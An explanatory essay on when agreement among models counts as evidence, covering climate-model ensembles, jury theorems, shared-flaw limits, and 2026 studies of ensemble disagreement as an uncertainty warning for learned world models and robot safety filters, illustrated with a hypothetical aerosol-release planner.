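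The argument uses a formula from the philosopher Wayne Myrvold. Each model's result has its own likelihood ratio, which compares how probable that result is if the claim is true and if it is false. For the whole ensemble,

combined ratio = product of the individual ratios / similarity penalty

The penalty is one ratio divided by another. Each ratio is the probability of getting all the results together, divided by what that probability would be if the results were unrelated. The first ratio assumes the claim is false, and the second assumes it is true.

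If the models are independent, both numbers are 1 and so is the penalty. But the penalty is also 1 if the results are just as closely related when the claim is true as when it is false. Similarity reduces the value of agreement only if it raises the probability of agreement more when the claim is false than when it is true.

Agreement therefore supports a claim whenever each result favours the claim on its own and the penalty is smaller than the product of the individual ratios. Dethier considers both conditions very easy to meet. The first fails only if some model is worse than a coin flip, so that a result favouring the claim is a reason to believe the opposite. Missing processes and simplifications usually just widen the margin of error around a model's estimate.

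There are exceptions. Suppose scientists knew that the models left out a feedback that would add 3 degrees to climate sensitivity. An estimate of 2 degrees would then suggest a true value of 5 and count against the claim that sensitivity is between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees.

The second condition fails only if the models are much more likely to agree on the claim when it is false. Dethier argues that scientists would have noticed this when testing the models, because errors would be larger where the models agreed. Knutti and colleagues found that errors were larger where the models differed more. That is reasonable evidence about climate models in general, but it can't rule out exceptions. For example, nearly all the simulations wrongly predicted more water vapour over dry land, and the error went largely unnoticed for decades.

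Dethier concedes that a very cautious person might still suspend judgement. Dethier claims only that nobody has to, and that the known flaws of climate models do not show that their agreement is worthless.

### What similarity costs

To show how strong the evidence can be, Dethier imagines ten models, each 1.5 times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false, so that one model's endorsement is only weak evidence. If the ten were independent and all endorsed the claim, the combined ratio would be 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 57.7. Dethier then divides this by a similarity penalty of 5, which leaves about 11.5 to 1. Someone who started at 50% should now be about 92% confident in the claim.

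Dethier calls these assumptions "overly pessimistic if anything". One way to test that is to calculate the penalty for ten exact copies of one model. If the first copy's result supports the claim, the other nine results are certain to support it too, so they add no evidence. The penalty must therefore cancel their contribution of 1.5<sup>9</sup>, or about 38, which reduces the combined ratio to 1.5, the same as for one model.

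| Similarity penalty | Combined ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent models) | 57.7 | 98% | 87% |
| 5 (Dethier's example) | 11.5 | 92% | 56% |
| 38.4 (exact copies) | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 57.7 | 1 | 50% | 10% |

A penalty of 5 is therefore quite generous. It amounts to counting the ten models as about six independent ones, since 1.5<sup>6</sup> is about 11.4. Pennell and Reichler's lower count, which keeps the error that all the models share, was only three or four distinct models among 24. Four independent models of this quality would give a ratio of about 5. The comparison is rough because Pennell and Reichler measured the similarity of error maps, not likelihoods.

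The example proves that related models can provide strong evidence together even when each has little value alone. The strength of that evidence depends on the penalty, and calculating the penalty requires knowing how often the models would agree on the claim if it were false. Nobody has measured this for claims about the distant future.

Some philosophers doubt that scientists should attach probabilities to such claims at all. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav, partly in reply to another of Dethier's arguments, defends the view that scientists should instead describe which outcomes are possible.

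### Questions that agreement cannot settle

Dethier attributes the limits of agreement to the kind of question scientists ask. Agreement can help decide between a claim and its denial, such as whether climate sensitivity is between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees or outside that range, but not between overlapping ranges. If every model gives a value between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees, then every value is also between 1 and 5. The ensemble agrees on both ranges, so its agreement is no reason to prefer one to the other.

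The ensemble would also agree that the value is between −100 and 100 degrees. We have reason to prefer the narrower range, but this reason comes from how the estimates are distributed inside it. Checking for agreement discards that information, because it shows only whether all the estimates fall within a given range. Dethier therefore recommends statistical methods that use the whole distribution.

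Agreement can single out one range of values if scientists know how accurate their methods are. In the early 20th century, the physicist Jean Perrin compared thirteen ways of estimating Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. He knew roughly how large each method's error could be, so he could look for the one range compatible with all the results. Climate scientists don't know their models' margins of error well enough to do this.

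Most current research on climate sensitivity is about overlapping ranges. In 2013 the IPCC judged that sensitivity was likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees, having previously put the lower limit at 2. It had combined several kinds of evidence, and the models it drew on gave a different range, from 2.1 to 4.7 degrees.

The aerosol planner faces both kinds of question. Whether the plan would cause a famine is a yes-or-no question, and agreement can be evidence about the answer. But before acting, the planner also needs to know whether the risk of famine is below 5%, below 1% or below 0.01%. These ranges overlap, and unanimous rollouts are compatible with all of them.

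### A shared cause with varied support

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, defends a form of agreement within families of models that are meant to share a causal core, such as the way greenhouse gases absorb and emit heat, and differ in the rest. The models may represent clouds or ocean mixing differently, often with separate observations to support each version.

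Her example is the warming of the 20th century. On average, 58 runs of 14 models that included greenhouse gases closely matched the observed rise of about 0.8 degrees. Nineteen runs of five models with only natural causes, such as volcanic eruptions, came out too cool. The models with greenhouse gases also produced a pattern of warming by region and altitude that differs from the one a brighter sun would cause. Since John Tyndall's work in the 19th century, laboratory experiments have confirmed that these gases absorb heat.

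Lloyd argues that the models' agreement and other evidence together support the causal core and, through it, the models' results. The models also match observations, and scientists have tested both the core and many of the varied assumptions separately.

Agreement adds to the evidence from observations by showing where a result comes from. If the warming appears whichever cloud scheme the modellers use, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one scheme. The ecologist Richard Levins, whose ideas Lloyd develops, argued that the more widely the other assumptions vary, the stronger the case that the result depends on the part the models share. He added that scientists must have separate grounds for trusting that part.

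By the same reasoning, an error that appears in very different models, such as the one about water vapour over dry land, probably comes from something they share.

Some of Lloyd's claims are too strong. She treats the models as randomly chosen experiments, although she notes that scientists assemble these collections for convenience. She holds that any variety at all adds support, but a small variation may add very little. The match with past warming was also not a pure forecast. Lloyd quotes the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl on how reassuring the match seemed, but notes that he went on to criticise the inference.

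For the aerosol planner, this approach gives good support to the claim that the plan would cool the planet. Volcanic eruptions have put reflective particles into the stratosphere and cooled the climate, and models with many different assumptions reproduce the cooling. The claim that no harvest would fail has no comparable support. It depends on how rainfall, soil and crops would respond to conditions nobody has observed, and the fifty rollouts do not vary the model's assumptions about any of them.

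### The floor set by a common flaw

If the members of an ensemble might all share one flaw, adding more members can't reduce the risk of false agreement below a certain floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan has a 10% chance of being harmful before anyone simulates it. There is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes every member predict that the plan is safe, whether or not it is. Without the flaw, each member detects a harmful plan 80% of the time, independently of the others, and never raises a false alarm.

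If the plan is safe, all the members predict safety whether or not they have the flaw. If the plan is harmful, the probability that *n* members all predict safety is

f + (1 − f) × m<sup>n</sup>

where *f* is the probability of the flaw, 0.05, and *m* is the probability that a working member misses the harm, 0.2. With one member this comes to 0.24. The remaining risk is therefore

0.1 × 0.24 / (0.1 × 0.24 + 0.9) ≈ 2.6%

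If five members all predict safety, the risk falls to about 0.56%. If a thousand do, it falls to about 0.55%. Adding members quickly shrinks the second term in the formula but doesn't change the first. If a flaw were impossible, five members would reduce the risk to about 1 in 28,000 rather than 1 in 180.

The likelihood ratio favouring safety after a unanimous result can never exceed 1/f, which is 20 to 1 in this example. After the first few members, the planner can make real progress only by reducing the chance of the flaw. Reducing it from 5% to 1% would lower the floor from 0.55% to 0.11%.

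A second large ensemble, built from a different world model, would also help. If its 5% chance of a flaw were independent of the first model's, the floor would fall to about 0.03%. But if the second model had a 50% chance of being flawed whenever the first was, the floor would fall only to 0.28%. Whether any of these risks is acceptable depends on what the harm would be.

The same limit appears in cryptography. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) examines the Rabin–Miller test, which computers use to check whether a large number is prime. Each round of the test detects a non-prime at least 75% of the time, so the chance that all 64 rounds miss one should be at most 1 in 2<sup>128</sup>. But a memory error could change a single bit of the program and make it accept every number.

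The researchers put the chance of such an error at about 2.6 in 10 trillion for a program that stays in memory for a month. After about 21 rounds, this exceeds the chance that the test itself would miss a non-prime. The real failure rate is then more than 2<sup>80</sup> times the intended one, and further rounds make almost no difference. Error-correcting memory does help, because it makes such errors less likely.

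### Jurors who have seen the same evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem, from the 18th century, describes a similar limit for juries. If jurors are each right more than half the time, and their votes are independent once the truth is fixed, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If twelve such jurors are each right 60% of the time, and guilt and innocence start out equally likely, a unanimous guilty verdict makes guilt about 99% likely.

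Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that real juries do not satisfy the theorem's conditions because the jurors all hear the same evidence, which may be misleading. For example, the wind might blow an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote to acquit will expect the eleventh to do the same, because the evidence must be misleading. If the votes were independent given the truth, the observer would learn nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

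In their model, the votes are independent once the evidence is fixed, and each juror is more likely than not to reach the best interpretation of it. A larger jury is more likely to reach that interpretation, but it can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Suppose the evidence misleads in 10% of cases, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and the other numbers stay the same. A unanimous guilty verdict from twelve jurors then makes guilt about 89% likely. No jury can raise this above 90%, so a court that requires 95% could never convict. Dietrich and List remark that even ten million unanimous jurors might not be enough.

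They also show that in a very large jury, unanimity counts for no more than an ordinary majority. If each juror interprets the evidence correctly 60% of the time, a 60% vote for guilt already reveals that the evidence points to guilt, and further votes for guilt add no information.

The planner's floor is a special case of this result. If the rollouts are the jurors and the world model is the evidence, Dietrich and List's formula gives the same 0.55%. Their result applies whenever new members only reprocess the same information, as more rollouts of one model do, and as additional networks trained on the same data largely do. The limit does not apply to members that add new evidence, such as a model fitted to observations the first one never used.

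### When unanimity lowers confidence

In the jury model, extra votes for guilt eventually stop helping, but they never make guilt less likely. Gunn and colleagues describe cases in which more agreement reduces confidence. In their simplest example, archaeologists want to know whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, and initially think both are equally likely. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive 70% of the time for British clay and 30% for Italian clay. But 1% of pots came from workshops that added the element during production, and these test positive 90% of the time, wherever they were made.

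After five positive results in a row, the probability that the pot is British is about 95%. After twenty it is about 62%, and after fifty it is back to almost exactly 50%. An ordinary British pot would very rarely test positive fifty times in a row, so contamination becomes the better explanation, and the test can't show where a contaminated pot came from.

The researchers applied the same analysis to police line-ups. Using data from an experiment, they assumed that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls as more witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses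 are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

Their oldest example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges. According to the Talmud, a defendant went free if all the judges found him guilty. Given the researchers' figures for juror accuracy and a 1% chance of a biased trial, guilt is only about 59% likely after a unanimous guilty vote. The probability rises to about 79% with one dissenting judge and about 99% with three. These numbers depend on assumptions about how biased trials work, and real judges would influence one another, but the calculation still gives a sensible reason for a rule that seems perverse.

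Unanimity lowers confidence in these cases because working witnesses or tests would rarely all agree, even if the claim were true. In the planner's example, working members never raised a false alarm, so they would always agree that a safe plan was safe. Suppose instead that each working member independently predicts harm for 10% of safe plans, and that everything else stays the same.

| Members that all predict safety | Remaining risk if working members never raise false alarms | Remaining risk if they raise false alarms 10% of the time |
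|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 0.56% | 0.91% |
| 10 | 0.55% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 0.55% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 0.55% | 9.2% |

If members occasionally raise false alarms, unanimous approval from fifty of them barely changes the planner's initial risk estimate of 10%. Fifty working members would all clear a safe plan only about once in 200 attempts, so the shared flaw is a much more likely explanation for their agreement.

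Monsoons sometimes fail and harvests are sometimes poor even without aerosol. If that would normally happen in one in ten of the planner's rollouts, fifty rollouts without a failed monsoon or poor harvest suggest that the model lacks the ordinary variability of the weather. A few bad harvests would make the ensemble more credible, provided they were no more common than in simulations without aerosol.

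Confidence can also recover as more results come in. Gunn and colleagues note that if even the contaminated pots gave slightly different results depending on their origin, enough tests would reveal that origin. The probability would fall at first and then rise towards certainty. A flaw that weakens an ensemble's ability to detect harm is therefore less serious than one that removes it, because a large enough ensemble can partly make up for the weakness.

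To tell which of these cases applies, the planner needs to know how its ensemble behaves on plans with known outcomes. Safe plans would show how often the ensemble agrees that a safe plan is safe, and harmful plans would show how often it unanimously clears a harmful one. Testing on harmful plans takes many cases. Even if the ensemble unanimously cleared none of 59 harmful plans, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. The harmful plans would also have to resemble the new one, which rules out this test for a sustained release of aerosol.

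## Disagreement as a warning: tests on learned world models

A planner with no record of similar plans can still measure how much its models disagree. AI researchers often use the spread among models trained on the same data, called ensemble disagreement, as a warning. The planner avoids actions on which the models disagree and trusts its forecasts for the rest.

Three studies published in 2026 compared disagreement among models with the errors it is supposed to warn about. Each found a different weakness, and one found that disagreement can fall when a change in the world makes the models' predictions much worse.

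### How planners use disagreement

Many of these methods come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns to act from a fixed set of recordings and can't test actions for itself. It learns a world model from the recordings, then searches inside that model for a strategy that earns a high reward. The search may lead to situations the recordings don't cover, where the model's predictions can be badly wrong.

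Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce this risk by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The number λ sets how cautious the planner is. Yu and colleagues proved that if the uncertainty is never smaller than the model's true error, and λ is large enough, the total penalised reward inside the model is a lower bound on the reward in reality. But they had no way to compute an upper bound on the model's error, so they used an estimate. Each member of their ensemble predicts a bell curve for the next state, and the standard version of MOPO uses the width of the widest curve. They also tried disagreement, measured as the largest distance between any member's prediction and the ensemble's average prediction.

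Both estimates helped on tasks that called for new behaviour. In one test, the recordings showed a simulated cheetah running, and the new task was to jump as high as possible while running. The average score was 4,017 with the standard penalty, 3,577 with disagreement as the penalty, and −981 with no penalty.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) use a cut-off instead in *MOReL*. In theory, their method treats a situation as unknown unless the model is guaranteed to be accurate there. In practice, they train four models and treat a situation as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a set amount. The rollout then stops in a state that carries a large penalty, so the planner learns to avoid unknown situations.

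A safety filter checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces any that seem dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built one for robots that work from camera images. They give the example of a simulated car that enters a forbidden area missing from the training data. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere, so a filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car enter. Their filter therefore also rejects actions that could lead to a situation where an ensemble's predictions differ too much.

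In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. It failed in 41% of 1,000 trials without a filter, in 30% with a filter that ignored disagreement, and in 20% with the new filter. The added caution also made more trials run out of time, 8% compared with 1% before.

The planner needs a limit on the model's error, but all three methods replace that limit with something the planner can compute. For example, Seo and colleagues chose the safety filter's cut-off using recordings of familiar situations, so that false alarms would be rare in such situations. This can't limit how often the filter misses an unfamiliar danger, because the recordings contain none. They also warn that a prediction can be wrong in a familiar situation, and they assume that no unknown disturbance occurs while the robot is working.

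Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, identify two assumptions behind using disagreement as a warning. The first is that the models' predictions differ where the training data were thin. The second, usually unstated, is that a new situation in the world also changes the models' inputs in an unfamiliar way.

### A slippery floor and a change of lighting

Khan and Šiljak tested disagreement on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. The world model, DINO-WM, has two parts. An image encoder turns each camera image into a set of numbers called features. Other researchers had already trained this encoder, and it stays frozen, meaning it isn't adjusted for the new task. A second network, the predictor, predicts the features of the next image from the features of the last three images, the pusher's position and velocity, and the next action.

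The researchers trained three predictors on the same frozen encoder, each with its own starting weights and sample of the recordings. To measure errors in physical units, they trained another small network to estimate the block's position from the features. They compared the predicted position with the true one in the simulator.

The researchers ran 200 pairs of rollouts. They gave both rollouts in a pair the same starting point and actions, but changed something partway through one of them. At each step, the predictors received the last three real images and predicted one step ahead, so their input could include evidence of the change.

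| Change | Physical error, relative to the unchanged rollout | Disagreement, relative to the unchanged rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of the block, when it happens | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting | 1 (same physics) | 1.13 |

The slippery floor nearly tripled the error, while disagreement fell by about a quarter. The lighting raised disagreement the most, although it had no effect on how the block moved. The shove could not have affected disagreement at the moment it happened, because the predictors had not yet received an image of it. Two steps later, after they had received one, disagreement was down to 0.74 of its normal level.

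A planner that used disagreement within the ensemble as an alarm would have done worse than one that raised alarms at random. When the alarm was set to go off in 5% of unchanged rollouts, it went off in only 2% of rollouts with a slippery floor and 3% of rollouts with a shove.

Friction affects how the block moves from one image to the next and can't be seen in a single image, so Khan and Šiljak asked whether the features lacked information about friction or the predictors failed to use it. They first trained a simple classifier to tell slippery-floor rollouts from normal ones using only the features of three images. It scored 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The features contained at least some evidence of the change, although the classifier may have relied on where the block ended up rather than how it moved.

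Next, they altered the predictors' input. In one version, they replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, which removed all sign of the block's motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the error in the predicted features by less than 3%, even though the block's sliding was causing the predictors' mistakes. In another version, they took the two earlier images from a different rollout, which raised the error by 6 to 65% and disagreement by 24 to 28%. The predictors were evidently using the earlier images, but they made almost no use of how the block had moved between them. The fully trained predictor that DINO-WM's developers released gave the same result.

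The cause was the training data, in which the block moved only while the pusher was touching it and friction never varied. The current image and the action were therefore almost enough to predict the next image, so a predictor could do well without learning to use the block's motion.

Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would probably not solve the problem. If no member uses the evidence that friction has changed, that evidence can't make their predictions differ, whatever their initial weights. This explains why disagreement didn't rise, though why it fell is less clear.

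The researchers have not tested more diverse ensembles. Their argument is convincing for members that differ only in their starting weights or their sample of the data. It does not apply to a member that estimates friction from the block's recent movements, because that member's predictions would change on a slippery floor while the others' stayed the same. Khan and Šiljak recommend predictors of this kind. The value of disagreement as a warning depends on whether at least some members use the relevant evidence.

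The study covers only one task and one world model, with three ensemble members that received about 5% of the training the released predictor had. More training or more members would change the level of disagreement, and so the alarm rates. Measurements of the block's position were also imprecise, with a typical error of 4.8 pixels, compared with 7.9 for the predictors themselves. But comparing each rollout with its unchanged twin removes much of this problem, and correcting for the measurement error increased the effect of the slippery floor on physical error from 2.79 to 3.04.

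Disagreement was more useful when nothing had changed. For predictions one step ahead, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking of the errors. When the predictors ran on their own output, as they do when a planner simulates a plan, the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step.

### Rollouts that return to familiar states

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examined longer rollouts in the type of world model behind Dreamer, a widely used system that learns from camera images. The model compresses what the camera has recorded into an internal state and predicts how that state will change. The researchers trained it five times on each of four simulated tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop. They also trained five more networks to predict the next internal state and measured the disagreement among them.

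They started rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states and let the model run for 50 steps without new images. Then they carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the robot's real position with the predicted one.

When rollouts started from familiar states, the error grew steadily while disagreement stayed low. When they started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level of the familiar rollouts, although the predictions were still inaccurate. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a region of internal states that draws rollouts towards it. The model had learned mostly about common situations, and its predictions tended to return to them even when the real robot was doing something else. Once a rollout returned there, all five networks had plenty of relevant training data, so their predictions agreed.

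For example, a simulated fall could turn back into ordinary running after a few steps. The networks would then agree about how the running continues, even though the real robot would still be on the ground.

Without new images, the model also predicted higher rewards than the robot received when it carried out the same actions. Its reward predictions were accurate when it regularly received new images. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar states were often ones in which the robot was performing well, since a robot in training spends more and more of its time doing what earns a reward. A planner that relies on such rollouts would then tend to predict good outcomes for risky plans, with little disagreement within the ensemble.

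The evidence for the attractor is weaker than the evidence that disagreement failed to track the error. It comes mainly from two-dimensional maps of how the internal state moved, drawn for the best training run on each task, and Berger and colleagues call these results observations rather than definitive findings. They also chose the unfamiliar starting states because disagreement was highest there, so some of its later fall could be regression to the mean. But that can't explain why disagreement stayed low as the error grew in rollouts from familiar states.

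The attractor may also be specific to this type of model. Khan and Šiljak looked for it in DINO-WM and did not find it. Disagreement in DINO-WM kept growing over 50 steps, but it became a poor guide to which predictions were worst.

The harm an attractor can do depends on how the planner uses disagreement. MOReL stops a rollout as soon as disagreement passes the cut-off, and Seo and colleagues' safety filter scores a rollout by its worst moment. A short burst of disagreement at the start is enough to trigger either method, even if the members agree again later. A planner that averages disagreement over the whole rollout could miss the burst. None of these approaches would catch a rollout that starts in a familiar state and goes wrong gradually, without a burst.

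### Ranking errors and sizing them

Disagreement can be used to rank predictions from most to least reliable, or to estimate how large their errors are likely to be. Singh (2026) tested both uses in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, on a world model of a four-legged robot. The model comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which adapts MOPO's penalty and measures uncertainty by the disagreement among five ensemble members. The model predicts the robot's joint positions, velocities and similar measurements, and uses no camera images.

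Over rollouts of 100 steps, the length the method uses, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. This is partly because both grow as a rollout gets longer, but disagreement also ranked the errors better than a step count did. In Khan and Šiljak's longer rollouts, however, a step count did about as well as disagreement.

The members' spread was far too small. If it had matched the typical error and the errors had followed a bell curve, about 68% of the true values would have been within one standard deviation of the prediction. At 100 steps, only 4.6% were. Weather ensembles often have too little spread as well, but rarely to this degree. Even one step ahead, before errors could build up, the figure was only 16%, and Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 to reach 68%.

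A planner might need the size of the disagreement as well as its ranking. Suppose a robot is about to put its foot down 5 centimetres from a ledge, and the members' predictions of where the foot will land have a spread of 1 centimetre. If that spread is accurate, the chance of stepping over the edge is about 1 in 3.5 million, but if it should be 6.6 times as large, the chance is about 22%. The robot could still use disagreement to choose the more predictable of two footholds, but it would be badly mistaken about whether either one was safe.

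Singh traced the shortfall to several causes. One is that the five members share 89% of their parameters, so they can differ only in what they do with the shared part's output. Separately trained networks were only slightly better. In a test on recordings left out of training, 48% of true values fell within one standard deviation for three separate networks, compared with 42% for five that shared a common part.

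The spread also depends on how the method runs its rollouts. At each step it averages the five predictions and gives the average back to all five members as the next input, which erases any difference between them before it can grow. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share of true values within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%, but the spread was still much too small. Some of the remaining error may come from the structure the members share, and their disagreement can't measure that.

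A planner could correct the spread by multiplying it by a constant, as MOPO's λ in effect already does. But the factor needed to reach 68% rose from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368. A constant chosen for the first step would therefore underestimate the error at step 100 by a factor of nearly five. Singh points out that MOPO's penalty only has to cover the error of a single step, so this growth is not a failure of the penalty. It is a problem for a planner that treats the final spread as a margin of error for the outcome.

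Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each rollout length on nine of ten recordings and tested it on the tenth. For the released model, this brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68%. But at 100 steps, only 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations, compared with 95% for a bell curve. Errors beyond two standard deviations were thus about three times as common as expected, and these errors matter most when the danger is a rare disaster. For models that Singh trained and then tested on new recordings, the share within one standard deviation averaged 67%, but only 72 of 180 separate checks were close enough to the target.

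These results come from one robot walking in one way on flat ground, in ten 20-second recordings. Nobody knows whether the released model was trained on those recordings, so its results may not show how it performs on new data. Singh did not train a robot with the penalty, so the study can't show how much the errors in size would affect the robot's behaviour. The physics also stayed the same throughout the test, so the high rank correlation doesn't show that disagreement would have detected a slippery floor.

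### Where disagreement has worked

The best evidence that disagreement works as a warning comes from models that, like the one Singh tested, receive a short list of physical measurements. When Kidambi and colleagues planned in a learned model without a safeguard, performance on several simulated walking tasks often rose and then collapsed. With MOReL's cut-off, learning was much steadier. The cautious model's predicted reward also followed the real reward closely and never exceeded it by much, so the cut-off worked as intended.

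*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several uncertainty measures with the true errors of learned world models. In a rollout of a simulated hopping robot, the variance of the ensemble's predictions followed the error most closely. Across the study, uncertainty was more closely related to a model's error than to distance from the training data, which is evidence that these measures can detect more than unfamiliar inputs.

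*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) used model uncertainty to set the length of each rollout, with longer rollouts where the model was more certain. This method learned simulated robot tasks better and from less data than leading alternatives. *Biased Dreams*, which shares two of its researchers, found that when an ensemble trained on physical measurements entered unfamiliar states, its rollouts became unstable and disagreement grew along with the error.

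A model that predicts positions and speeds may be easier to monitor because its errors lead to combinations that are absent from the data, where the ensemble's members were free to learn different things. In Dreamer's model, errors could lead back to familiar internal states. The first model also receives speeds as input, so it doesn't need to work them out by comparing images.

But the tests of MOPO and MOReL checked only one of the two assumptions, because the planner had to behave in new ways while the physics stayed the same. The cheetah that had to jump was subject to the same gravity and friction as the cheetah in the recordings. New behaviour leads to unfamiliar inputs, which disagreement can detect. If the ground had become slippery, the positions and speeds might at first have looked familiar, and the ensemble members could have agreed on the wrong result.

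The protection had limits even when the physics stayed the same. Yu and colleagues used recordings of a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead to teach it to run at an angle. MOPO did well at 30 degrees and fairly well at 45, but at 60 degrees its score was less than half that of the best recorded run, and at 90 degrees it was below zero.

Disagreement has also helped with camera images. For the block-pulling robot, a filter that used disagreement cut failures by a third compared with one that ignored it, but the robot still failed in one trial out of five.

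### Errors that only observation reveals

High disagreement is usually worth acting on. When the members' predictions differ widely, at least some must be wrong, and a planner that avoids actions with high disagreement often does better. Low disagreement is much weaker evidence. It shows that the members learned similar responses to inputs like the current one, so a short-term prediction is more likely to be good if the world still works as it did in the training data. It can't show that the world hasn't changed or that a long rollout is still accurate. The amount of disagreement is also a poor guide to the size of the error.

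The aerosol planner could easily be in the position of Khan and Šiljak's predictors. Fifty networks trained on ClimateSuite's simulated releases would probably agree about the effects of a proposed release because it would resemble their training data. If real particles grow or spread differently from the simulated ones, nothing in the networks' inputs will indicate this.

Khan and Šiljak also measured the observed prediction error, the difference between the features that a model predicted and those of the image that arrived. Unlike disagreement, this error rose on the slippery floor, to 2.08 times its normal level. It rose to 5.08 times that level when the block was shoved. An alarm based on the error, again set to go off in 5% of unchanged rollouts, detected 85% of the largest shoves, while disagreement detected 6%.

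*When World Models Lie* (2026) presents a safety filter based on prediction error. The filter compares each prediction with the next observation and uses recent errors to estimate how far off the next prediction could be. It then evaluates an action by the worst outcome within that range, so it becomes more cautious after the model has made large mistakes. Because the filter checks predictions against observations, it can detect an error that all the ensemble's members share.

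The check depends on what the encoder preserves. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter that works on encoded images can distinguish only situations that the encoder keeps distinct. If the features contain no trace of a hazard, the predicted and observed features can match while the hazard grows.

The more basic limit is that during planning, each rollout runs on the model's own predictions, with no observations to check them against. If the floor becomes slippery after the last real image, every ensemble member predicts exactly what it would have predicted on a normal floor. The error can appear only after the robot has moved and the camera has recorded the result.

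For a robot that takes many small steps, this delay is often acceptable. It can push the block a little, notice that the block slid too far, and slow down. The aerosol planner could likewise make a small release and compare the particles' size and spread with its predictions. But that comparison would not cover effects that appear only at full scale or after many years, such as changes in the monsoon. The planner would see its first error in predicting those effects only after it had already acted.

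## Selection: agreement on a plan chosen because the models liked it

A planner usually generates many plans, scores each one with its world model and keeps the plan with the best score. If the members of its ensemble agree that this plan is good, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be for a plan proposed for other reasons. The planner would have discarded the plan if the members had given it low scores, so any plan it keeps will have high ones.

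Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner generates 100,000 candidate plans. Of these, 100 are excellent. Another 100 are bad but look excellent to every member because of a flaw all members share. Each member also wrongly approves 1% of the remaining plans, independently of the others. The planner keeps only the plans that every member approves.

| Members | Excellent plans kept | Bad plans kept, shared flaw | Bad plans kept, separate mistakes | Share of kept plans that are excellent |
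|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 998 | 8% |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 48% |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |

The second and third members remove nearly all the plans that only one member had wrongly rated as good. Further members change nothing, because every member rates both remaining groups as good. Half of the plans the planner keeps are bad, even though the flaw affects only 0.1% of the candidates. A test on 1,000 random plans would turn up about one example.

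Suppose that a team of engineers proposes a plan without using the models. Half of their plans are excellent, and the flaw affects one in a thousand of the bad ones. If all fifty members approve the plan, the probability that it is excellent rises from 50% to about 99.9%, because a bad plan would almost certainly have failed this test. The planner's own choice faced no such test, because its search would have produced a unanimously approved plan even if no candidate had been excellent.

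A planner is more likely to choose a bad plan if it keeps only the one with the highest score. Errors in the model can give a flawed plan a higher score than even an excellent plan could achieve in reality. If the flawed plans score even slightly higher than the excellent ones, the planner will always choose a bad plan.

### The optimiser's curse

Selection inflates estimates even when the models have no flaw in common. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered an analyst who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option should, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even if the errors in the estimates average zero, because an option is more likely to be picked if its value happens to be overestimated.

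If three options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-rated option is overestimated by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate falls to 0.54 if the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart, according to corrected figures from Smith and Winkler (2007). It grows with the number of options. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest-rated of 1,000 equally good options is overestimated by about 3.2 standard deviations, and the highest-rated of 100,000 by about 4.4.

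*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who had described the effect independently in 2007, points out that the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet if all the estimates are equally reliable. The mistake is to expect it to do as well as estimated. But if some estimates are much less reliable than others, the search tends to favour those, which makes the choice itself worse.

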